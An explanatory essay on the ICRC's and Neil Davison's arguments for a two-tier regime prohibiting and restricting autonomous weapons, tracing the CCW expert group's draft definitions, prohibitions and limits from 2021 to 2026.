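# Neil Davison, the ICRC and the two-tier drafts on autonomous weapons

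## Neil Davison, the ICRC and the two-tier approach

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. Since 2021, governments meeting in Geneva have worked on rules that follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others. The ICRC, whose mandate is to protect and assist the victims of armed conflict, supports that structure but has found much of the drafting too weak. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at its headquarters, has been one of its main public voices on the subject.

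### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, explosive remnants of war and other matters. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC's *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) treats that ban as preventive, which makes it a natural precedent for a protocol on autonomous weapons.

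Member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS) two years later. The group is open to all member states and works by consensus, so a single objecting state can keep a sentence out. Agreement on any paragraph is provisional until the whole text is agreed. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) opens by stating that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group also has no power to negotiate a treaty. A briefing note by the campaign organisation Article 36, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), explains that the mandate covers only "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

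The ICRC attends as an observer. It can speak, submit papers and propose wording, but it has no vote and cannot block a text. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, its president at the time, Peter Maurer, told diplomats in May 2021 that it was up to states to decide whether to adopt new rules and what to put in them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, however, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably take their cues from the ICRC.

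### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, as the states in the expert group agree. Three of its rules recur throughout the drafts.

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: the harm they expect to cause to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
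- Precautions in attack: they must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, which includes cancelling or suspending an attack when circumstances change.

Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected; lawyers call them *hors de combat*. All of these rules require people to judge each attack in its particular circumstances. In 2019 the expert group agreed that humans retain responsibility for decisions to use force and cannot transfer accountability to machines.

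### Davison's argument

Davison trained as a biologist and holds a doctorate in peace studies. According to his speaker profile at AMLD, a machine-learning conference, he worked at the University of Bradford and the Royal Society before he joined the ICRC in 2011, and he led its contribution to the UN debates on autonomous weapons. Undated profiles from the ICRC and Just Security list him as a scientific and policy adviser in the ICRC's Legal Division.

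Davison explained his reasoning in full in a March 2021 interview for *Stay In Command*, a podcast series from the Australian disarmament group SafeGround. He argued that engineers could in theory add autonomy to any weapon, so it is better understood as a method of using force than as a class of arms. His concern is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target and does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The consequences are therefore "always unpredictable to a degree", even if nothing malfunctions. Davison asked of such users, "how do they assess the risks and how do they manage those risks?"

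The legal difficulty follows from that ignorance. With an ordinary weapon, the attacker picks a target, a time and a place, and can weigh the likely civilian harm against the military gain. With an autonomous weapon, in Davison's words, "you activate a weapon and it triggers itself", so the attacker must make that judgement in advance for a class of possible strikes. Better sensors would reduce mistaken identifications but would not remove this problem, because a vehicle that was a lawful target at launch may have stopped being one by the time of the strike.

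Davison did not conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some air-defence systems already shoot down incoming missiles in an autonomous mode. Their users cannot predict each shot, but they limit the system to a narrow task against objects and keep civilians out of the area, so the unpredictability does not put civilians at risk. He was worried about future mobile weapons, possibly controlled by machine learning, that target people in cities. His argument supports distinguishing between uses, and the two-tier structure fits it well.

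He also made an ethical argument that does not depend on error rates. Only people have legal obligations and moral responsibilities, he said, so machine calculations "are not equivalent to human judgment, and they never will be". If nobody has deliberated about a killing, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the person killed.

Davison conceded that the harder question is how much human control is enough. His answer came from a 2020 report that he wrote with Vincent Boulanin and two other colleagues for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It sets out three overlapping kinds of control.

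- Control over the weapon's parameters: the types of target, how long the weapon operates autonomously and over what area, and a means of switching it off.
- Control over the environment, where the main consideration is how many civilians and civilian objects are present.
- Control through human-machine interaction: supervision, the ability to intervene, and software whose working the user can understand and predict.

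The three trade off against one another. Davison noted that in a complex urban setting, the user needs a smaller area and a shorter period of operation to keep the same degree of control.

### The ICRC's position of May 2021

When Davison gave that interview, the ICRC was asking only for "internationally agreed limits" and had left open whether these should be law or policy. On 12 May 2021, it recommended new legally binding rules in three parts (ICRC, 2021).

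It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It would also prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to apply force against persons. It would restrict all others through a combination of four kinds of limit: on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or military radars; on the duration, area and scale of use; on the situations of use, for example to places without civilians; and on human-machine interaction, to ensure supervision and timely deactivation. These are essentially the controls Davison had listed in March, except that the limits on targets are now separate from those on time and space.

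The prohibition on unpredictable weapons rests on existing law, which already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC reasoned that if the people responsible cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike, they cannot limit its effects or explain afterwards why it hit a particular person or object. It said machine learning was a likely cause of this problem, particularly where a system changes its targeting parameters during use. Davison went further in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an undated explainer published after the position, which included among the weapons to prohibit those that learn their targets during use "and perhaps machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons in general". The "perhaps" is important because a ban on all machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons would cover far more of what armed forces now want to build.

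The ICRC gave both legal and ethical grounds for prohibiting anti-personnel weapons. A standard target profile cannot capture all the ways in which civilians take part in fighting, or in which soldiers surrender or react to wounds. A person's legal status can also change after a weapon is launched and before it strikes. The ICRC therefore found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. This judgement about risk does not imply that every conceivable use is illegal, so a state can accept it and still prefer to restrict these weapons rather than ban them.

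The ICRC added that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines. A week later, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* cited a UN panel's report on fighting in Libya in 2020. According to the panel, armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons had hunted down retreating forces, and the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The quoted passage does not establish that any of them selected a person without that link, but it casts some doubt on the ICRC's statement.

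Some states objected that new rules were premature because nobody had shown enough humanitarian harm. The ICRC responded by pointing to landmines, which are also set off by their victims and have well-documented effects on civilians. The comparison supports the general worry about weapons that fire themselves, but it is less relevant to a modern system that can tell a tank from a tractor. For such systems, the ICRC had to rely mostly on reasoning from how the weapons work. Davison had acknowledged in March that there is less information from the field on the actual consequences of new weapons.

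### How two tiers entered the talks

Others had proposed combining prohibitions and restrictions before the ICRC did. Article 36 pointed out in May 2021 that it, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and an ethics committee of the French defence ministry had all proposed something similar. The ICRC's authority helped make this approach the common frame of the debate.

The two-tier approach entered the expert group's own drafting that August, when the group's chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, circulated a paper halfway through the session. The paper separated "fully" autonomous weapons, which states would prohibit, from "partially" autonomous ones, which they would regulate. Laura Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* traces the paper's central idea to a French-German proposal. The official version of that proposal, *Outline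 for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), contains a commitment not to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". Other weapons would be permissible subject to legal review, human responsibility, limits in space and time, and sufficient human control throughout the system's life.

Richard Moyes (2021), the director of Article 36, welcomed the chair's structure in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* but criticized its first tier. He argued that armed forces do not build weapons to escape their own command, and that merely activating a system could count as bringing it under command. A ban on weapons outside command would therefore forbid almost nothing. It would also allow a weapon that is within a chain of command but that its user cannot understand. The criticism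 is hard to answer. The ICRC's first tier instead depends on how predictable a weapon's effects are and whether it targets people.

Others wanted a longer list of prohibitions. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that ten states, including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines, proposed a protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and those without sufficient predictability or oversight. By the end of the year, according to Bruun, delegations seemed to be converging on regulating weapons by how people use them rather than by their level of autonomy, and on prohibiting those that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law.

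The group decides by consensus, and it adopted none of this. In December 2021 it agreed on only a few paragraphs, and many delegations regarded Russia's opposition as a major obstacle. The substance went into a chairperson's summary, which carried less weight. Sixteen states then complained jointly, saying that those who invoke a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom". At the review conference that month, Maurer (2021), in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, asked for a decision to start negotiations. Members instead gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022.

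The ICRC endorsed the two-tier structure by name in *Autonomous weapons*, a statement to the March 2022 session. It noted that most member states had said they were ready to renounce autonomous weapons that pose unacceptable risks and to set limits on all others, and that "this two-tiered approach aligns" with its own recommendations. The two positions were less closely aligned than this suggests, because states had not agreed which risks were unacceptable, while the ICRC had two definite categories in mind.

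The gap showed that summer, when Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden asked the group in their *Working paper* (2022) to seek consensus on "a two-tier approach". They based it on the recognition that weapons which cannot comply with humanitarian law are already "de facto prohibited", and they kept the French-German wording about systems completely outside human control. The paper included no ban on targeting people. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring programme, reported that China drew its own line between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons, and that Ireland warned the July session that prohibiting systems "beyond the pale" was a useful start but not enough.

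The group adopted its 2022 report on 29 July after stripping out most of the content. The ICRC then repeated that keeping sufficient human control would require binding rules that prohibit certain types of autonomous weapon and strictly regulate all others. Support for the two-tier approach had nonetheless grown. SIPRI found in its yearbook account of 2022 that most states could accept it as one possible way to proceed and that a handful opposed it.

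### Three positions

One camp holds that existing law is sufficient and that any new document should only restate or explain it. Humanitarian law binds the users of every weapon, however new, and France, Japan, Russia and the United States all argued in 2021 that it contains no explicit requirement of human involvement. The camp also argues that delegating some tasks to machines might improve compliance, for instance through greater accuracy, so a premature ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia opposed any new rules, while the United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct. An advantage of this position is that military powers would not have to accept any new obligations. However, it leaves open how existing rules apply when the attacker does not pick the target, and states in this camp disagree with many others on that question.

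The ICRC wants new rules that clarify existing law and also add to it. It argues that the proper comparison is between a person who uses a weapon against a target they have chosen and a person who uses one that will strike something they have not specifically chosen, rather than between humans and machines. Its proposed additions meet the most resistance. When it proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects, and only those military in nature, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether the limits were legally feasible.

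Many other states and campaigners want a treaty based on meaningful human control that would prohibit any weapon people cannot use under such control. Most delegations favoured "human control" as the standard in 2021, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who opposed the term. Under the tests Moyes proposed for it, a user must be able to understand the system, rely on it, and limit where and for how long it operates. The ICRC shares most of this programme but is less attached to the phrase. In a March 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that the principle of human control should guide a treaty even if the text did not list it as a requirement.

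The seven European governments do not fit neatly into any of these camps. They accepted both tiers, but put weapons they already considered unlawful in the first.

### The drafts

Commentary on these talks often confuses several texts with one another. The 2023 text was a draft report by that year's chair, Flavio Damico of Brazil. The rolling text, a set of elements that the next chair revised repeatedly, began only in 2024.

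- 6 August 2021: Pecsteen's chair's paper, with further versions on 9 August and 20 September.
- 25 July 2022: the first draft of that year's report. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists revisions of 28 and 29 July.
- May 2023: Damico's draft report, which led to the group's 2023 conclusions. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) describes the result as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations.
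- July 2024: the first rolling text, from Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who had taken over as chair that year.
- 26 November 2024, 12 May 2025 and 18 December 2025: revised versions of the rolling text.
- July 2026: the draft report on the sessions of 2024 to 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) locates the set of elements in its paragraphs 25 to 46. The group's last scheduled session on it ran from 31 August to 4 September, ahead of the convention's review conference in November.

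## Which weapons the drafts cover and which they prohibit

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Each prohibition in the drafts applies only to weapons that meet the definition, so a narrow definition would weaken every rule that depends on it. Damico's draft report of May 2023 defined autonomous weapons by how they function, in wording close to the ICRC's own. The ICRC noted wide support for this wording and regretted that the final report left it out. In the final report, states referred only to weapons "based on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", which names a field of technology without setting its limits. A government could therefore accept the 2023 conclusions and still claim that they covered none of its own weapons.

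In den Bosch returned to the question in May 2024 with two candidate definitions. One covered any weapons system that "can select and engage a target without human intervention". The other covered only "fully autonomous unmanned technical means" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* (Varella, 2024), written for Reaching Critical Will, records that the ICRC backed the broader definition at the consultation on 6 June. The ICRC warned that notions like "fully autonomous" would make the rules largely ineffective by confining them to a small class of weapons. Existing practice supports this warning, because an operator supervises almost every autonomous weapon now in use.

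The ICRC also repeated its opposition to the word "lethal". States that shared its view argued that death results from how people use a weapon and is not a property of the weapon. Others replied that the word is in the group's mandate and keeps defensive systems out of any prohibition. Israel added that covering non-lethal force would draw the group into policing, which lies outside the convention. In den Bosch suggested a footnote under which "lethal" would include any system capable of causing death, injury, destruction or damage, to people or objects. The footnote would have removed most of the word's limiting effect, but the group did not agree on it.

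The first rolling text, which in den Bosch (2024) reproduced in his *Chair's summary*, followed the broader candidate and also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. Without this addition, a manufacturer might escape the rules by fitting a button that an operator presses without looking at the target.

The group went through four versions of the definition in the last week of August 2024. Varella (2024) writes in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that each was significantly weaker than the one before. The fourth, which appeared on the Friday afternoon, dropped the reference to nominal human input, which most of the room had supported. Panama and Costa Rica said that nobody had consulted them. The ICRC objected that the draft contained language from closed-door consultations and that most delegations "did not get to see exactly how this sausage was made".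 Without knowing why a phrase has changed, a delegation cannot easily tell which weapons its drafters want to leave out. Some delegations defended the new version as an attempt at compromise, and in den Bosch recorded a suggestion that nominal input could go elsewhere in the text.

By the time of the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the definition covered a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The extra verb, "identify", could have excluded a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified, because it does not perform all three tasks alone. A sub-paragraph limits this exclusion by stating that a weapon still meets the definition when an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

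The ICRC accepted the definition in paragraph 25 of the July 2026 draft report, even though it still contained the term "lethal". It called the definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch put on record an interpretation that supports the ICRC's judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, so a weapon's purpose or primary function makes no difference. A drone built for reconnaissance would count if it could also select and strike targets by itself.

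He also clarified that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people responsible for the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, as distinct from a general class. If those people specify only a category and the machine determines which members of it to strike, the weapon stays within the definition. This distinction is easy to apply to a column of tanks under observation, but harder once the column has scattered.

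### The prohibition of 2023 and its replacement

The 2023 conclusions prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with" humanitarian law. The ICRC concluded that this added nothing to existing law, since using such a weapon is already unlawful. The rule also applies only to use, so it does not stop a state from developing a weapon that is unlawful by design. It arguably does not cover weapons that are lawful only in some circumstances, because one lawful use shows that a weapon is not "incapable".

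The ICRC thought the most important fault was perhaps the lack of guidance on which types of weapon fail the test. Without it, governments could agree on the wording of the rule and still disagree about which weapons it prohibits. The prohibition also barely reflects ethical perspectives, although the group had recognised that these should guide its work.

The ICRC was right to include the word "arguably". Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with weapons that are lawful in other circumstances, and the 2023 conclusions affirm that this law applies in full, so the omission did not reduce civilians' protection. But the group missed a chance to explain how that protection works when a weapon selects its own targets.

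The rolling text of July 2024 replaced the single sentence with several prohibitions. They covered:

- weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, including the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions;
- the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering by design or nature;
- attacks on civilians or civilian objects with autonomous weapons;
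- the deployment or use of weapons whose effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled", as the law requires in the circumstances;
- weapons that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement".

The rule on anticipating effects was the most useful fix. It depends on the circumstances, so it can forbid a weapon in a town and permit the same weapon at sea. It also gives commanders something definite to check before they activate a weapon. The ban on weapons without appropriate control adds a loose criterion, since states can disagree about what is appropriate. The provisions on civilians and unnecessary suffering restate existing law. None of the five provisions singles out a type of weapon by its target or technology. Varella noted that the text did not mention ethical considerations.

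The draft improved less on development. Two provisions prohibited certain weapons outright, which implies that states should not build them, but the text did not state this explicitly. By July 2026 the prohibitions were in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the draft report, and the ICRC wanted to keep all four. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed the old paragraph 34, which, according to Austria, had dealt with manufacturing among other matters. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, which revived part of the ICRC's complaint about the 2023 text.

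### Weapons with unpredictable effects

The ICRC still bases its case for banning unpredictable weapons on the existing prohibition of indiscriminate ones. In December 2025, its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* applied that prohibition to weapons that function in opaque ways and compared using them to "blind firing".

The ICRC wants the ban to cover weapons that are unpredictable by design, and also the use of a soundly designed weapon when its user cannot sufficiently foresee the effects. The rolling text largely met the second demand. Paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft, which succeeded the rolling text, prohibits use where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. The drafts are less specific about weapons that are unpredictable by design.

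The July 2024 text separately required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". In ordinary usage, a predictable weapon behaves as its user expects, and a reliable one does so consistently. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct what happened, and explainability lets people understand why. Damico's 2023 draft had a similar list, which most delegations supported, but it was left out of the final conclusions.

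Russia wanted to delete the new paragraph, arguing that its terms were not legal categories and that consensus on them was unlikely. The United States argued that existing humanitarian law did not require them and that they had no place in a legal instrument. Even many supportive delegations first wanted a shared understanding of the terms.

The objection is strongest against explainability. Soldiers have always used weapons whose workings they could not explain, and thorough testing can show how a system performs without revealing why it produced a given result. Humanitarian law is concerned with the effects of an attack. Predictability is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because an attacker who must limit effects has to foresee them to some degree. The need for predictability therefore follows from rules that Russia and the United States accept, even though the word may be new to the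 law.

The ICRC's reasoning is less secure on machine learning. Its concern is clearest for a weapon that continues to learn after launch, since nobody has tested the version that eventually strikes. It also doubts that commanders could anticipate the effects of complex swarms, whose behaviour they can predict only in probabilities. But artillery crews work with probabilities too, so uncertainty alone cannot make a weapon unlawful. The user's knowledge of the range of likely outcomes, and ability to keep civilians out of it, matter more. A model that engineers have trained, frozen and tested may meet that standard even if one that keeps learning does not. Yet the ICRC lists machine-learning weapons in general as likely to be unpredictable.

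The requirement was still in the draft on 3 September 2026, in a clarified form that in den Bosch hoped would bridge the differences. Citing a Washington Post investigation, Tan (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that American and Russian diplomats had the requirement for "predictable" and "reliable" operation deleted on the final day. When in den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week, he described a weaker condition, that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript of the preparatory meeting).

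### Weapons that target people

The text never included a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, though several delegations asked for one in August 2024 and the ICRC was still asking two years later. The ICRC's 2025 paper develops the argument from 2021 that a stored target profile cannot reflect a person's legal status.

One of its examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law protects the thief from attack if they steal for personal gain, but not while they steal to help the enemy, because they are then taking a direct part in hostilities. The two thefts may look identical to a sensor. Surrender is also ambiguous. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may make much the same movements as one about to raise it.

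Humanitarian law forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a swarm of weapons unable to recognise when people have surrendered or are incapacitated could breach this rule, because it would be expected to strike many such people.

Other reasons concern risks outside war. In August 2026, the ICRC warned that police and security forces might adopt anti-personnel autonomous weapons, even though human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

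The ICRC also cites the precedent that states have banned anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets but still permit comparable weapons against vehicles and equipment. It wants states to act early, as they did with blinding lasers, while armed forces still typically use autonomous weapons against objects.

It proposed the ban as a new paragraph, 35 bis, for the 2026 report. The paragraph would prohibit states in all circumstances from developing and using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon with a target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first phrase follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine, and the second extends the ban to weapons that recognise people from a distance, for example by their shape or heat.

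### The case against new prohibitions

The broadest objection is still that existing law is sufficient, and Russia repeated it at the September 2026 preparatory meeting. In 2024, India, Israel, Russia and the United States pressed the group to keep to language it had already agreed. Pakistan answered that the group would not have needed a three-year mandate just to readopt the old conclusions.

A better argument for caution than the wish to avoid reopening old debates is that when a special rule repeats a general one in different words, lawyers will ask whether the difference is deliberate. The 2024 text referred to effects that users cannot anticipate and "control", while the 2026 draft used "limit", the verb in existing law. Either "control" is stricter and sets a special standard for autonomous weapons, or it means the same as "limit" and the new rule has created doubt for no benefit.

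A document that restates only some existing rules may also suggest that the omitted ones matter less. Switzerland, which supports the two-tier approach, said in September 2026 that it would check whether the text preserved existing obligations "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". This was a sensible precaution, because Türkiye said the next day that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that "must" reflected only each state's own obligations. It also declined to acknowledge that the formulations were settled customary law.

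Another objection is that the duty to take precautions cannot by itself justify prohibiting a weapon everywhere. The duty binds the people who plan an attack and depends on what is feasible at the time. If a commander fails to take feasible precautions, the attack is unlawful, but the weapon may remain lawful for others to use. The ICRC's answer, which is partly a matter of policy, is that states have often banned weapons that general law would have allowed in some situations, because they judged the humanitarian risk too high.

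The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025) records that India, the United States and Australia also resisted references to "development and use" throughout the text. Their objection rests on the principle that a violation occurs when someone uses a weapon, and that the same design may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A ban on development would require states to judge a weapon before they knew where it would be used. Pakistan replied that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons precisely to stop unlawful ones early. It asked what the group would do about weapons that could never comply because of their design. Pakistan's reply is convincing for those weapons, but less so for the much larger number whose lawfulness depends on the setting.

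The ICRC bases its case for the anti-personnel ban on a risk of violations, so opponents can look for situations in which that risk is low. For example, soldiers defending an isolated post against an infantry assault, in terrain without civilians, might activate an autonomous weapon for ten minutes or call in artillery, which cannot recognise surrender either. A total ban would rule out the autonomous weapon even if it caused fewer deaths than artillery. The ban would also protect soldiers on foot but not tank crews, although the law protects the wounded of both groups equally.

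Some of this can be answered. An artillery crew fires at a chosen place and time, and an observer can call off the fire when people surrender. A tank also remains a military objective in a way that a wounded soldier does not. The example of the isolated post still shows a real drawback of the ban. Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on how far one trusts armed forces to use such weapons only at isolated posts. The ICRC's own account of military trends gives reason for doubt, since it describes wider ranges of targets and growing interest in swarms.

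Opponents of new bans were more successful at the November 2026 review conference. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were dropped from the group's next mandate after Russia objected.

### One drone under three wordings

Suppose a commander sends out a drone to strike any armed person it detects within four square kilometres over the next two hours, and the drone recognises a human figure carrying a rifle. The definition, as in den Bosch reads it, covers the drone because the commander has specified a class of targets and the drone determines which individuals to attack.

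The 2023 wording would probably not prohibit the drone, because its makers need only describe one lawful use, such as on a barren island held entirely by enemy troops. If the commander instead sends it over a farming district where civilians carry rifles to protect livestock, the attack may well be illegal, but under the general law of distinction rather than the 2023 prohibition.

The July 2024 wording would make a difference in the farming district, because the commander does not know who will be carrying a rifle or why, and so cannot anticipate and control the effects as the law requires. The island is a harder case. The drone might be highly predictable there, because it will reliably strike anyone with a rifle, but that includes a soldier walking forward to surrender with the rifle still slung over one shoulder. A lawyer could argue that the commander should have foreseen the surrender,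 or that the drone lacked appropriate human judgement, but another could reply that surrender was unlikely in the two hours available.

Paragraph 35 bis would prohibit developing the drone or using it in either place, because its target profile represents a person. Nobody would need to estimate the number of farmers or the chance of surrender. If the makers reprogrammed the drone to strike only pickup trucks with mounted machine guns, the paragraph would no longer cover it, even though each strike would probably kill the people inside.

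## How the drafts limit the weapons that stay legal

The drafts would not prohibit a drone that strikes only pickup trucks with mounted machine guns, provided that its user can anticipate and limit the effects. The same is true of most weapons that meet the definition. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), the ICRC reminded the expert group that a broad definition did not mean a broad ban. The protection of civilians from most autonomous weapons therefore depends on the second tier.

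### The limits of 2023 and 2024

In the 2023 conclusions, states agreed that they should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and train the people who operate it. The ICRC called these limits important and thought that users had to apply them anyway to comply with humanitarian law. But it noted that armed forces generally did so already, and that such general categories needed elaboration before they could have any "real effect". This criticism is fair, because a government could follow the whole list without changing any weapon or order. For example, every drone's battery already limits how long it can operate, and "vehicles" is a type of target.

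The ICRC took the missing detail from its 2021 position, which would allow only military objectives by nature as targets, ban use where civilians or civilian objects are present, and require effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. It repeated the requests about targets and civilians in June 2024 at the consultation that Varella describes, seven weeks before the first rolling text came out.

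Under that text, as in den Bosch reproduced it, states "must":

- ensure appropriate control and human judgement across the weapon's entire life cycle;
- limit the types of target;
- limit the duration, area and scale of the operation, including by ensuring that an operator can deactivate the weapon "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- limit the number of engagements the weapon can undertake;
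- ensure that the weapon cannot modify its mission parameters without appropriate control and human judgement;
- train and instruct operators.

The cap on engagements would force someone to look again before an attack continues. This is useful because a strike changes the scene, as survivors run, drivers turn round and ambulances arrive. The rule on mission parameters would stop a weapon sent against radars from adding trucks to its targets halfway through, which had been one of the ICRC's worries about machine learning.

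The text only partly met the ICRC's request on deactivation, because "and/or" gives manufacturers a choice. A weapon that nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself after two hours, even though it might do harm in the first ten minutes. The military reason for allowing this is that a strict duty of supervision would rule out autonomous weapons where an enemy jams radio links, since a jammed link cannot carry an order to stop. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that drones can operate in those conditions.

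The July text did not restrict targets to military objectives by nature or keep the weapons away from civilians. That August, some delegations said the group still had to decide on specific limits for targets, time, area and engagements. The December 2025 version contains no figures either, which is probably sensible because a time limit that suits an ocean could be too long over a market. Its limits on targets, duration, area and engagements are meant to ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. An area is therefore too large if they can no longer foresee what the weapon will do in it. This partly provides the elaboration that the ICRC had asked for in 2023.

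Other changes weakened the list. The "must" of July 2024 had become "should". The rule on mission parameters now expressly covered real-time machine learning, but it applied only where the system "significantly" modified those parameters, and the text did not define "significantly".

### Areas with civilians

The ICRC made little progress with its proposal to keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present. The nearest equivalent in the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS is a recommendation to limit operation to "a defined perimeter" to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians, but such a perimeter can enclose a town.

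The ICRC's rule would heavily restrict armed forces. The rule of proportionality, by contrast, does not forbid an attack merely because civilians are nearby. Nearly all battlefields on land contain civilian objects, and a single farmhouse would be enough for the ICRC's rule to apply. Read literally, the rule would also stop an army from defending a city's power station with guns that automatically shoot down incoming drones, even though the guns would protect civilians. It would be much less restrictive at sea or in an empty desert. When the ICRC proposed additions to the draft report in August 2026, it included wording for its limit on targets but none for this rule.

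### Military objectives by nature

The limit on targets appeared in tentative wording in the text of 26 November 2024, and the ICRC cites the versions of 12 May and 18 December 2025 as examples of drafts that contained it. By July 2026, the draft report no longer included it.

The December provision was weaker than the ICRC's description suggests. It recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", a term that humanitarian law does not define. The ICRC takes this to mean military objectives by nature. A government could instead read it as covering every military objective, and the provision would then only repeat the existing ban on attacking civilian objects. The ICRC's proposed paragraph 36(b) bis would remove the ambiguity by using the full legal phrase.

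Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by its nature. A bridge may qualify by its location, a hotel by the enemy's plan to make it a headquarters, and a bus by its use to carry troops. In each case, the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

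The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. The enemy may lawfully attack the bus during that journey, but once the soldiers get off, it returns to purely civilian use. If someone activated an autonomous weapon against the bus during the journey, its sensors may detect the same bus an hour later, when it is full of civilians. A tank, which is military by nature, has no civilian use to return to. The ICRC claims only that the risk of hitting a protected object is "significantly lower" with such targets, and that modest claim is persuasive.

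Sweden nevertheless wanted the item deleted. One objection to it is that any object's military status, even a tank's, depends on the circumstances. Destroying a tank that is in a museum, or that its crew has abandoned, would bring no military advantage. A commander who relied on the label "military by nature" might skip the assessment that the law requires.

Lawyers also disagree about which objects are military by nature. Warships clearly are, but an army truck of a commercial make is harder to classify, as is a radar that serves both an air force and civilian flights. A pickup with a machine gun is also difficult, because the gun is military by nature but the truck may be military only by use. If such pickups don't count as military by nature, autonomous weapons could legally target a regular army's tanks but not the pickups an armed group fights from.

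The bus example shows why the point about changing circumstances supports the ICRC's position. If an object's status can change between activation and strike, states have good reason to limit these weapons to objects whose status changes least. Some risk remains, but striking an empty, abandoned tank mostly wastes ammunition, while striking the bus kills its passengers. The example doesn't settle the disputes over trucks and radars, because nobody thinks a bus is military by nature. States could narrow those disputes by agreeing on a list, starting with the ICRC's own examples of missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

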